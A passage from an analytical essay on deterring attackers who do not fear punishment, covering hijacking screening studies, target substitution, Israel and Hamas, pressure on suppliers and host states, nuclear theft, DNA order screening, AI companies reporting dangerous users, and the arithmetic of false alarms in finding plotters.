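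Landes credited about 55 per cent of the prevented hijackings to the searches before boarding, and the rest to the higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun. Screening also contributed to the higher chance of arrest, because a hijacker's threats are less convincing if the crew know that he has been searched and is probably unarmed.

To test whether hijacking had simply gone out of fashion, Landes added the number of hijackings in other countries to his equations. The estimated effects of arrest and long sentences hardly changed. The test is imperfect because other countries were tightening their security at about the same time.

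His figures also suggest that disturbed people respond to obstacles. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers arrested before 1973 to mental institutions, and two of the 12 arrested afterwards. If screening had discouraged only the sane, the share sent to institutions should have risen, but it fell. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the argument in "Who counts as undeterrable" that a person can reason badly about most things and still be deterred.

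Landes estimated that screening cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting the time passengers spent in queues. He calculated that this was worth paying only if being hijacked was at least as bad for the average passenger as losing between $77,000 and $219,000. That condition was hard to meet when most hijackers wanted transport or money, but it became much easier to meet after the hijackers of September 2001 used airliners to kill almost 3,000 people.

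A later study, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), collected 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed 826 of them, up to 1985, by the number of days until the next attempt. Attempts became less frequent after the United States introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. These two measures and an agreement in which the United States and Cuba promised to return or prosecute hijackers all came within about a month of each other, so the study can't separate their effects.

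The measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings but had no clear effect on terrorist ones. This is roughly what a pessimist about deterrence would expect. The lack of a clear effect may be partly because the study dated the measures by their introduction in the United States, while many foreign airports installed metal detectors later.

Dugan and colleagues also confirmed earlier work showing that hijackers copied successful hijackings. They describe a study of the United States from 1968 to 1972 in which the sociologist Robert Holden (1986) estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts, typically within weeks, while failures led to none. At that rate, attempts keep increasing if more than half succeed and die out if fewer do. Making attacks fail can therefore prevent some attacks by people who never see the defences.

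### Armed guards and attackers who want to die

Guards have a poorer record against people who expect to be shot. Jillian Peterson, James Densley and Gina Erickson (2021) examined 133 shootings and attempted shootings at American schools from 1980 to 2019, nearly a quarter of which had an armed guard present. After allowing for differences between the schools, they found that the death rate was almost three times as high where there was a guard. They suggested that an armed officer may even attract an attacker who wants to die.

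The result does not show that guards cause deaths. Schools with guards may have been more dangerous to begin with, and their attackers may have brought more powerful weapons because they expected resistance. The study also includes only schools that somebody attacked or tried to attack, so it would miss any school that a would-be killer avoided because of its guard.

Lucy Sorensen, Shawn Bushway and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by comparing schools in places that narrowly won federal grants for school police with schools in places that narrowly missed them. The officers reduced fights and some other violence, but not incidents involving guns. School shootings are so rare that a modest effect on them would be hard to detect. Still, neither study gives much support to the hope that a visible guard will deter someone who intends to die there.

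### When attackers go elsewhere

A defended target may only send the attacker to another one. Suppose a man wants to kill as many people as he can, and will give up his life only if he expects to kill more than 30. He is considering two places, a station where a successful attack would kill 100 people and a market where it would kill 60. (The figures are invented.)

| Defences | Expected deaths at the station | Expected deaths at the market | What he does |
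|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% of 100 = 80 | 90% of 60 = 54 | Attacks the station |
| Station only | 40% of 100 = 40 | 90% of 60 = 54 | Attacks the market |
| Station and market | 40% of 100 = 40 | 30% of 60 = 18 | Attacks the station |
| Station strengthened again, and market | 25% of 100 = 25 | 30% of 60 = 18 | Stays at home |

Guarding the station ends attacks there, but it reduces expected deaths only from 80 to 54, or by about a third. An official who looked only at the station would overstate the benefit. The man gives up only when every target he knows of is worth less to him than his life.

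Attackers can change their methods as well as their targets. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 to see what happened after governments introduced new defences. Metal detectors were followed by fewer hijackings but more hostage-taking of other kinds. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations rose, since diplomats still had to leave the building. Dugan and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear fall in terrorist hijackings, and so no lost hijackings for terrorists to replace with other attacks. The two studies used different data and methods, and it isn't obvious which is right.

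Stronger defences may lead groups to substitute suicide bombing for other kinds of attack. Eli Berman and David Laitin (2008) found that insurgent groups tend to choose suicide attacks when their targets are too well protected to destroy in other ways. A bomber who doesn't need to escape can get much closer. A state that strengthens its defences may therefore face fewer attackers, but a larger share of them will be people it cannot threaten with prison.

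Attackers do not always switch to another target when one is protected. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make ordinary crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in about a quarter of the comparisons, and in about as many, crime fell in places the measures didn't cover. But most thieves are opportunists, and a person who has spent months preparing to kill has more reason to look for another way to do it.

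### Israel and Hamas

Israel has tried to use denial against a whole organisation. The Palestinian Islamist group Hamas began sending suicide bombers into Israel in the 1990s, and Israel could not guard every bus and café. Kirchofer describes Israel's policy as cumulative deterrence by denial. Over many rounds of fighting, Israel stops some attacks and punishes others, and by doing both it aims to make the enemy lose hope that violence will achieve anything.

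Kirchofer follows the policy from the 1950s onwards, but his evidence on suicide bombing comes mainly from the violence that began in 2000. Israel built a barrier in the West Bank, added checkpoints and improved its intelligence. According to one account he cites, its security service was stopping 95 per cent of attempted attacks by 2004. The barrier helped partly by forcing separate cells to work together, which gave Israel more chances to discover them. Israel also killed Hamas's leaders, who planned the campaign but did not carry out its suicide attacks. Deaths and injuries from Hamas's suicide attacks fell steeply after 2003, and there were none in 2007.

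Hamas turned to rockets instead. Israel and Hamas fought wars in Gaza in 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, and the calm after the first two did not last. After the third, Hamas held its own fire and arrested members of smaller groups who launched rockets. In 2017 Kirchofer thought deterrence was the easiest explanation for this calm, since Hamas had replaced much of its arsenal and still wanted to destroy Israel. He added that there is no direct evidence of why an attack doesn't happen, and that the threat would probably return if the conditions that drove Hamas to violence remained.

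Fighting broke out again in 2021, but Hamas largely stayed out of two later clashes between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad. Many Israeli officials took this as a sign that Hamas was deterred. On 7 October 2023 thousands of fighters led by Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, which Israel had recently rebuilt with sensors and an underground wall. They used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. An inquiry by the Israeli army concluded in 2025 that the army had been wrong to believe that Hamas did not want a large war.

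Hamas's leaders had been planning the attack since at least early 2022 and had avoided smaller clashes to keep Israel off guard, according to minutes of Hamas meetings that The New York Times reported in 2024. In terms of the inequality, they were waiting for a higher *w*. At least the last two years of the calm after 2021 were part of the preparation. This doesn't show that the calm Kirchofer observed in 2017 was also a deception, and the fall in suicide bombings was real. But an enemy may be quiet because it has given up or because it is preparing an attack, and we can't tell which by counting quiet years. About 1,000 Israelis died in the wave of violence that began in 2000, fewer than on the day of the attack.

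Defenders of Israel's approach can reply that denial was missing on 7 October. The army had relied on the fence and stationed few troops behind it, and Hamas attacked because it correctly expected to get through. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that deterrence depends on defences that never lapse, because an attacker can watch for years and choose when to strike.

### Where denial stops working

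Some attackers hardly care which target they hit. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Even a city that puts barriers around its main squares can't put them around every crowd.

Denial also deters little when an attempt uses almost none of an attacker's resources and he stays free after failing. In that case *k* is close to zero, and a 1 per cent chance of success may be worth taking again and again. Hackers are often in this position. So was Aum Shinrikyo, which kept trying to spread germs through years of failure because the police barely interfered.

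Even very good defences let some attacks through. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, as the Israeli figure for 2004 implies, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent. A country can survive a few suicide bombings, but a single pandemic could kill billions.

A contagious disease combines these difficulties. It could spread from almost anywhere and one release might be enough, so guarding particular places would do little. Zilincik and Sweijs distinguish four points at which a defender can frustrate an attack: before the enemy has the means, while the attack is on its way, during the fighting, and after the damage has begun. For a disease, the first and last are the useful ones. Keeping materials out of an attacker's hands depends largely on their suppliers. Limiting the damage means detecting outbreaks quickly and having vaccines, treatments and protective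 equipment ready.

Limiting the damage from an attack discourages the most ambitious attackers most. Someone who wants publicity needs only a few people to fall ill, but someone who wants to end humanity fails if a tenth of it survives, so good public health could make his plan almost hopeless. Whether he would then give it up depends on what else he values. He may try anyway if he thinks his own life is worthless and has nothing better to do.

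## Deterring suppliers, helpers and host states

A person who doesn't fear punishment may still need money, materials or shelter from people who do. Financiers have fortunes and families to lose, chemists have careers, landlords have buildings, and governments have countries. Indirect deterrence threatens these enablers instead of the attacker.

Suppose an attacker expects to die in his attack, so the threat of prison does not deter him. His financier would give up one year of freedom to see the attack succeed, but plans to go on living. If helping carries a 10 per cent chance of a 15-year sentence, the financier's expected punishment is a year and a half, so he refuses. The attack then depends on whether the attacker can find the money elsewhere.

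### One helper or many

Suppose the threat makes any given helper refuse 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs three particular people, and cannot replace any of them, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three (10 per cent of 10 per cent of 10 per cent). But if ten independent firms sell what he needs, the chance that at least one sells it to him is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

| Kinds of help needed | One possible helper for each, 90% refuse | Ten possible helpers for each, 90% refuse | Ten possible helpers for each, 99% refuse |
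|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 42% | 0.9% |
| Three | 0.1% | 28% | 0.09% |

Threats are most useful against helpers who are hard to replace. When there are many sellers, deterring most of them makes little difference if a few are careless.

The figures in the table are calculated as if helpers decide independently. If the same belief makes all three willing, the chance of getting help from all three could be as high as 10 per cent. Aum Shinrikyo had its own chemists, money and land, so the police had few outside helpers to deter.

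Helpers can also tell the police. Suppose 30 per cent of the sellers who refuse also report the request, and the police then stop the buyer. Each time he approaches a seller, he has a 10 per cent chance of a sale and a 27 per cent chance of a report. With ten sellers, his chance of buying before anyone reports him is about 27 per cent, down from 65 per cent if nobody reports him. How much a report helps depends on what the police do with it. In August 2001 staff at a flight school in Minnesota became suspicious of a student named Zacarias Moussaoui and called the FBI, which arrested him. He was a member of al-Qaeda, but the FBI did not search his belongings until after the attacks of 11 September.

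### The Taliban and their guest

The Taliban government of Afghanistan sheltered Osama bin Laden despite warnings. In 1999 the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand him over, and it imposed sanctions when they did not. In 2001 American diplomats told the Taliban that the United States would hold them responsible for al-Qaeda's attacks. After 11 September the Taliban again refused to hand him over. The United States began bombing on 7 October, and by December the Taliban had lost every major city.

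Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, thinks that the fall of the Taliban taught other governments what sheltering terrorists could cost. In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, announced that he would give up his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The wars may have helped, but Libya had been negotiating for years to escape the sanctions that followed the Lockerbie airliner bombing of 1988, and two months before the announcement Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying parts for its nuclear programme. In 2011 NATO's bombing helped rebels to overthrow and kill Qaddafi, and North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. A threat to a host state comes with a promise to leave it alone if it complies, and Qaddafi's overthrow made that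 promise harder to believe.

In 2020 the Taliban agreed with the United States not to let al-Qaeda use Afghan soil to threaten it, and in 2021 they returned to power. In July 2022 an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in central Kabul. The Taliban were apparently still willing to host al-Qaeda's leader, but al-Qaeda has not carried out another large attack on the United States from Afghanistan. Trager and Zagorcheva expected something like this, because a powerful state will respond roughly in proportion to the attack. A sponsor may therefore get away with supporting small attacks but has strong reasons to prevent large ones.

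Fisher also points out that support for terrorists ranges from active to very passive, and that some governments that tolerate them are American allies. A threat to overthrow an ally for tolerating terrorists is hardly credible.

### Why a state would keep its bombs

*Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes President George W. Bush's June 2002 warning that "unbalanced dictators" might secretly give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. That fear was one reason for invading Iraq.

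The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose figures on attribution appear in "Attackers who cannot be identified", think the fear that a state would give terrorists a nuclear weapon is unfounded. They summarise their case in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). A ruler who did not fear retaliation could launch the weapon himself, so only one who feared it but expected to stay anonymous would have reason to use terrorists.

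Lieber and Press think a ruler would be foolish to expect that he could secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon without being identified. He would be unlikely to give his most valuable weapon to strangers, so he would choose a group he had worked with for years, and that history would lead investigators to him. Iran would not trust its survival to the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, and Pakistan would not trust its own to Hezbollah. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only state sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, so there would now be at least two suspects.

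The victim of a nuclear attack might retaliate without proof of who supplied the weapon. Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* describes Lieber and Press's case in which Hezbollah attacks Israel with a nuclear weapon and Israel suspects that Iran supplied it. They doubt that uncertainty about Iran's role would hold Israel back, so Iran might suffer for something it had not done. This risk, the *q* in the inequality from "Who counts as undeterrable", normally weakens deterrence, but here it also gives Iran a reason to make sure that Hezbollah never gets a nuclear weapon from anybody.

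The argument is strong for rulers, but a state contains many other people. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) recounts that two Pakistani nuclear scientists met bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001. The government later put them under house arrest. The threat of retaliation against Pakistan would not necessarily have deterred two men who believed that the country's nuclear capability belonged to all Muslims.

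Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, thought North Korea's rulers were the only ones who might really give nuclear material to terrorists if they did not fear retaliation. They had sold missiles abroad and helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Bush said the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material.

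Litwak and Levi disagree about what the threat should be. Litwak would state openly that a deliberate transfer could lead the United States to remove the regime by non-nuclear means. Levi prefers substantial strikes on military targets that would most likely stop short of overthrowing it. He argues that a government that had sold one bomb might have sold another, and the United States would need its help to find the second. Rulers who expected to lose power whatever they did would have no reason to help, which is again the problem of marginal deterrence. Litwak's threat is probably better at preventing the first sale and Levi's at limiting the damage after it.

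### Punishing carelessness

Theft is a likelier route to nuclear terrorism than a deliberate handover, according to the Real Instituto Elcano's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11*. Bunn reports in *Beyond Crises* that the International Atomic Energy Agency documented some 18 thefts or losses of plutonium or highly enriched uranium from 1993 to 2007 that the states concerned confirmed. This raises the question of whether to threaten governments that were merely careless.

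In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006), Robert Gallucci, who negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea for the United States, proposed what he called expanded deterrence, which would threaten states instead of the would-be nuclear terrorists. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material had been used. Litwak quotes the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who argued that Pakistan's government would hardly ignore another illicit nuclear trader if it believed that investigators could trace the material and that its own people would suffer for an attack. Joe Biden, then a senator, took a middle position in 2007. He wanted to hold countries accountable if they helped terrorists directly or were "willfully neglecting" their duty to guard nuclear material.

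Levi thinks that threatening states that are careless with their nuclear material would make nuclear terrorism more likely. Russia and Pakistan face terrorists of their own, so the prospect of a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad already gives them a stronger reason to guard their material than anything Washington might do. A threat to attack Russia would also not be credible. Such threats could stop both states from cooperating on security and from reporting a theft while the material could still be recovered.

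Threatening to punish governments whose material is used in an attack can lead them to conceal losses, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a government discovers that material is missing. If it says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack and a 60 per cent chance that investigators then trace the material to it, so its risk of punishment is 18 per cent. If it raises the alarm, the chance of an attack falls to 20 per cent, but everyone will know where the material came from, so its risk of punishment is 20 per cent. The government does better to keep quiet, although reporting the loss would cut the chance of an attack by a third. If the punishment is halved for governments that report promptly, reporting carries the equivalent of a 10 per cent risk of full punishment, and the government does better to report.

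Fear of the United States can also make weapons less secure, as it has in Pakistan. Litwak reports that some Pakistani officials regard the United States as a greater threat to their nuclear weapons than terrorists. Pakistan moves its warheads by road from site to site, partly to protect them from an American raid, which makes them easier to steal for anyone who learns the route. The United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, but Pakistan never let American experts visit the sites.

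Cooperation has a better record in securing nuclear material. Over four nuclear security summits, the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015. The summits led to the removal of about 3,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some 100 bombs. That was only about 4 per cent of the world's stock, since the summits dealt only with civilian material.

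Since 2008 the United States has had a policy of holding "fully accountable" any state that supports or enables terrorists seeking such weapons, but it has not said what that means for a state that is merely careless. Litwak likes this vagueness because it may frighten governments into better security without committing the United States to retaliate. He admits that pressing the threat too hard would discourage the cooperation he also wants. Levi would have the United States explicitly rule out retribution for carelessness in most cases. His argument is stronger for thefts that have already happened, because a government that has lost enough uranium for a bomb needs a reason to report the loss.

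### The Khan network

The largest known case of private nuclear trade involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, who returned to Pakistan from the Netherlands in the 1970s with stolen designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of foreign businessmen and engineers. Litwak reports that Libya paid about $100 million for some 4,000 centrifuges and drawings for a crude warhead, but it had too few trained scientists, and much of the equipment never left its packing crates.

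The punishments were light. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. He remained under house arrest until 2009. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted three engineers from one family who had supplied the network, but none had to spend more time in prison. The United States did not impose sanctions on Pakistan, whose help it wanted against al-Qaeda.

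Trager and Zagorcheva's work suggests why this was a mistake, or at least a choice with serious drawbacks. Punishing one financier or supplier warns others who might do the same later. A government that ignores this when it weighs catching him against a quarrel with the country that protects him will punish too few helpers.

In April 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups and to control the materials and exports that could help them. It aims to leave suppliers with no country to operate from. Compliance is uneven, however, and a supplier needs only one country with weak controls. The committee that oversees the resolution can ask states for reports but cannot punish them.

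### What a helper has to know

A threat can influence a helper only if he knows, or could find out, what he is helping with. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to punish only those who meant to help an attack, or also those who should have suspected one.

American law has two main offences of giving "material support", which covers money, training, weapons, lodging and much else. One applies to anyone who supports a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. The supporter must know of the designation or of the group's terrorism, but he need not intend any attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government could apply this law even to people who wanted to teach two such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The other offence covers help for a list of violent crimes, by anyone, if the helper knows or intends that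 his support will be used for one of them. ("The law's shift from punishing harm to preventing it" discusses punishing people for such help before any harm has occurred.)

Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State, with the second offence. They said that he had sent the Palm Springs bomber, Guy Bartkus, about 80 kilograms of an explosive ingredient and had spent two weeks at his house early in 2025. Park flew to Europe a few days after the bombing. Poland sent him back, and the FBI arrested him in New York on 3 June. He died in a federal jail three weeks later, so no court tested the accusations.

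If the accusations were true, the threat of a long sentence did not stop Park, who seems to have shared Bartkus's wish that people would stop having children. The firms that sold the chemical had no such beliefs, so a rule aimed at them might have worked better. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in December 2007 to regulate sales of this chemical, a common fertiliser, but the department never finished the rule it proposed in 2011. The European Union restricts sales of such chemicals to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

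Victims can also sue helpers for damages. In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one of them, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the Islamic State was using their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The justices held that a company is liable only if it consciously and culpably took part in the wrongdoing, and that giving the group the same service as a billion other users was not enough.

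The Supreme Court contrasted the companies with the partner of a burglar named Bernard Welch, the defendant in an earlier case. For years she had kept the books and typed the letters for his business in stolen goods. When he killed a householder during a burglary, an appeal court held her liable for the death, although she had not known that he planned to kill anyone. The Supreme Court thus left room to hold a helper responsible for a crime she did not foresee, if she had deliberately joined the criminal enterprise. American courts have in effect treated online companies as Levi wants careless states to be treated.

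### The attacker's family

Some governments threaten an attacker's relatives, even if they gave him no help, because he cares about them. Fisher retells a story by the Israeli general Doron Almog about a merchant in Gaza in 2003. An Israeli agent phoned the man and told him that his son was preparing a suicide bombing, and that if it went ahead, Israel would demolish the family's home and cut off the father's business. The father talked his son out of it.

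Some statistical evidence supports the tactic. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2015) studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses during the violence that began in 2000. They found that suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of suicide bombers and other attackers, but rose after it demolished houses because of their location. An Israeli military committee had concluded in 2005 that punitive demolitions did more harm than good, and the army stopped them for several years.

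Fisher concludes that the United States could deter terrorists only by doing things Americans would find repugnant, such as targeting bombers' families. This overstates the case, since prosecuting a willing financier is not repugnant. But punishing relatives who have done nothing wrong is, and a state that does so gives up the principle that innocent people should not be punished.

### Screening orders for DNA

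Many biologists buy synthetic DNA instead of making it themselves. The companies that sell it can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening may stop an attacker who does not care about prison, because the company can refuse to supply him. The threat of a penalty then needs to deter only the company. Many of the largest firms have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when they formed an industry group for the purpose.

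The voluntary system is weak because firms can choose not to screen. If nine firms screen every order perfectly and a tenth does not screen at all, a patient buyer will find the tenth.

In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. This gives sellers a commercial reason to screen, but attackers without federal funding can still buy from companies that don't. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace the policy with a stricter one within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and in early 2026 American senators from both parties introduced a bill to require it.

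A duty to screen DNA orders is easier to enforce than liability for an eventual attack. Inspectors can place test orders and fine any company that fills them, even if it could never pay damages for a pandemic. Under Shavell's three-stage scheme, the state is penalising a dangerous act without waiting for harm. The duty does not cover firms in countries that have not adopted it or laboratories that can make their own DNA.

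### What AI companies know about their users

An AI developer is in some ways like a DNA company, since its product could help an attacker and it can refuse to serve him. Investigators in the Palm Springs case said Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Legislators have so far mostly required developers to take precautions and disclose them. Since January 2026 a California law has made the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act has required similar assessments of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025.

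These laws barely cover what a company should do when a customer seems dangerous. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June after its systems flagged violent content. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. The Wall Street Journal revealed this ten days after the shooting. OpenAI then said it would report more cases and would have reported this one under its new rules. It also found that she had opened a second account.

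A report might not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the family, had been called to the house over her mental health, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. But they didn't know what she had been writing, and knowing might have changed how seriously they took her.

Neither Canadian nor American law required OpenAI to call the police. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they come across, but lets them decide whether to disclose threats to life. Therapists have had a stronger duty in some places since 1976, when the California Supreme Court ruled in the *Tarasoff* case that they must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens.

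A duty of this kind can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that adopted mandatory duties to warn at different times and estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that patients might stop confiding in therapists, or that therapists might avoid dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could have affected the estimate, and people may not treat a chatbot like a therapist. But AI companies face a similar risk, because a user who expects one company to report him can switch to another that doesn't report users.

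Heavy penalties for failing to report also encourage over-reporting. A bank that faces a large fine for missing one suspicious customer, but no penalty for reporting a hundred innocent ones, will report nearly everybody. American financial firms filed more than four million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. "Finding an attacker before the attack" discusses how police could find the few that matter.

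### When suppliers leave, and when nobody is needed

Penalties on suppliers can also drive out the honest ones. Suppose a firm sells a useful chemical to 10,000 customers a year at a profit of $10 each, $100,000 in all. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody uses its product in an attack and a court orders the firm to pay $10 million. Its expected liability of $200,000 exceeds its profit, so it stops selling, and thousands of lawful customers have to look elsewhere. A rival with only $1 million in assets couldn't pay the full award, but because it can't lose more than it has, its expected loss is $20,000 and it stays in business. If the law instead fined firms for failing to make a $2 check on each customer, the checks would cost the first firm $20,000 a year. Both firms could then stay in business and would have a reason to check.

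Banks have sometimes dropped customers rather than risk breaking the rules against financing terrorism and laundering money. In February 2015 a California bank that handled most of the money Somalis in the United States sent home closed the accounts of the companies that transferred it, because it could not be sure of complying. Families in Somalia, one of the world's poorest countries, depended on these payments. Some of the money probably moved to informal channels, which are harder for investigators to trace.

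Indirect deterrence fails when an attacker needs no help. Kaczynski made many of the parts for his bombs by hand in a Montana cabin, and no supplier could have recognised an order as suspicious. If an attacker needs three irreplaceable helpers and each has a one in ten chance of agreeing, his chance of getting all three is one in 1,000. If technology lets him do without one of them, his chance rises to one in 100, and if he needs only one helper, it is one in ten. AI models could reduce the number of helpers an attacker needs by replacing an expert adviser. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still refuse a user or report him, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download can do neither.

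## Finding an attacker before the attack

If an attacker works alone and does not fear punishment, the state has to find him while he is still preparing. How reliably it must do this depends on how many people might try and how much risk society will accept.

### How many attempts the police must stop

Take Sotos's 180,000 capable people, and suppose that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to end civilisation in any year and that every attempt the police miss succeeds. There would be 0.18 attempts a year on average, or one about every five and a half years. To keep the chance of catastrophe near 0.1 per cent a year, the police could miss only one attempt in 180, which is an interception rate of about 99.4 per cent. If *r* is the yearly risk that society accepts, the required rate is

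1 − *r* / (*E* × *P*)

where *E* is the number of capable people and *P* is the chance that each of them tries in a given year. The table keeps *P* at one in a million and *r* at 0.1 per cent.

| Capable people | Attempts a year | Interception rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 67% |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 96.7% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 99.4% |
| 1.8 million | 1.8 | 99.94% |

With 180,000 capable people, Israel's reported interception rate of 95 per cent in 2004 would leave a 0.9 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, or about 60 per cent over a century. Even the 99.4 per cent rate leaves a chance of nearly 10 per cent over a century. The police could intercept a smaller share of attempts if attackers often failed on their own. If nine attempts in ten would have failed anyway, a rate of 94.4 per cent would be enough.

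A state could hardly learn from experience whether it was stopping 99.4 per cent of attempts. By the rule of thumb used earlier for nuclear-armed states, it would have to stop about 540 attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 180. At 0.18 attempts a year, that would take about 3,000 years.

Interception also has three stages. Somebody has to notice the plotter and recognise that he is dangerous, and the police have to reach him in time. If each stage works 99 per cent of the time, the overall rate is only 97 per cent. To reach 99.4 per cent overall, each stage has to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

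### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, and a test catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a plotter. The test is very accurate, but only one person in a million is a plotter, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If an investigator needed 40 hours to check each flagged person, checking them all would take about 2,300 investigators a full year.

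A second test can shorten the list. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it leaves 98 plotters and about 100 innocent people, so about half the people on the list are plotters. But two tests often make the same mistakes. One might flag a historian of terrorism for the books he buys, and the other for the websites he visits. If the second test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent people on the first list, 10,000 of them remain. Each extra test also misses some plotters. The first test misses one of the 100 and the two together miss two, which is too many for a 99.4 per cent interception rate.

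Another way to shorten the list is to search only among people with the means to do great harm. Suppose 180,000 of the 100 million have the means, including five of the plotters. The first test alone would probably flag all five, along with about 180 innocent people. Detectives could investigate each of them. The other 95 plotters still matter, but they can't yet cause mass death. This approach works only while the means are rare and the state knows who has them.

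Searching by means also avoids some of the problems of judging intent. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out that judging what people intend is much more subjective than judging what they can do. Evidence of capability includes training and suspicious purchases, while evidence of intent includes a person's friends, reading and online searches. The council warned that treating people as suspects because of their associations and intellectual interests is a step towards guilt by association and thought crime.

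### Searching databases for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials considered searching large databases for patterns of behaviour that might reveal a plot. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail.

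They accept that predictive data mining works in business. A retailer can study thousands of good customers and advertise to people who resemble them. More than 90 per cent don't respond, but a wasted letter costs only about a dollar. Credit card companies can learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, but terrorist attacks are too few and too different from each other to train a computer to recognise preparation. The fallback is to look for anyone unusual, and plotters can avoid detection by behaving normally.

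Jonas and Harper describe an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Soon after the September 11 attacks, he searched for people in the United States with characteristics that he thought might suggest links to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. His list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers.

Jonas and Harper considered Asher's list a failure because more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not hijackers, even though Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. The list was still impressive in that one name in 240 was a hijacker, compared with about one person in 16 million in the whole population, and the FBI could have investigated all 1,200 people. But it missed 14 of the 19, and nobody knows how many would have been on it if Asher had made it in August 2001.

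Jonas and Harper prefer that investigators follow leads from known suspects. In January 2000 American intelligence learned of a meeting of terrorists in Kuala Lumpur that included Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the future September 11 hijackers. Al-Hazmi later appeared in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name. The FBI began looking for the two men only in late August 2001, when it gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent and allowed him 30 days to open a case. The hijackers shared flats, telephone numbers and a credit card, so finding two of them could have led to others.

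Following a suspect's connections is good advice for a conspiracy of 19, but it requires a first suspect. A lone attacker who has never met a known terrorist has no such connections. Computers also have the fewest examples of this kind of attacker to learn from, so Jonas and Harper's objection to data mining is even stronger in his case.

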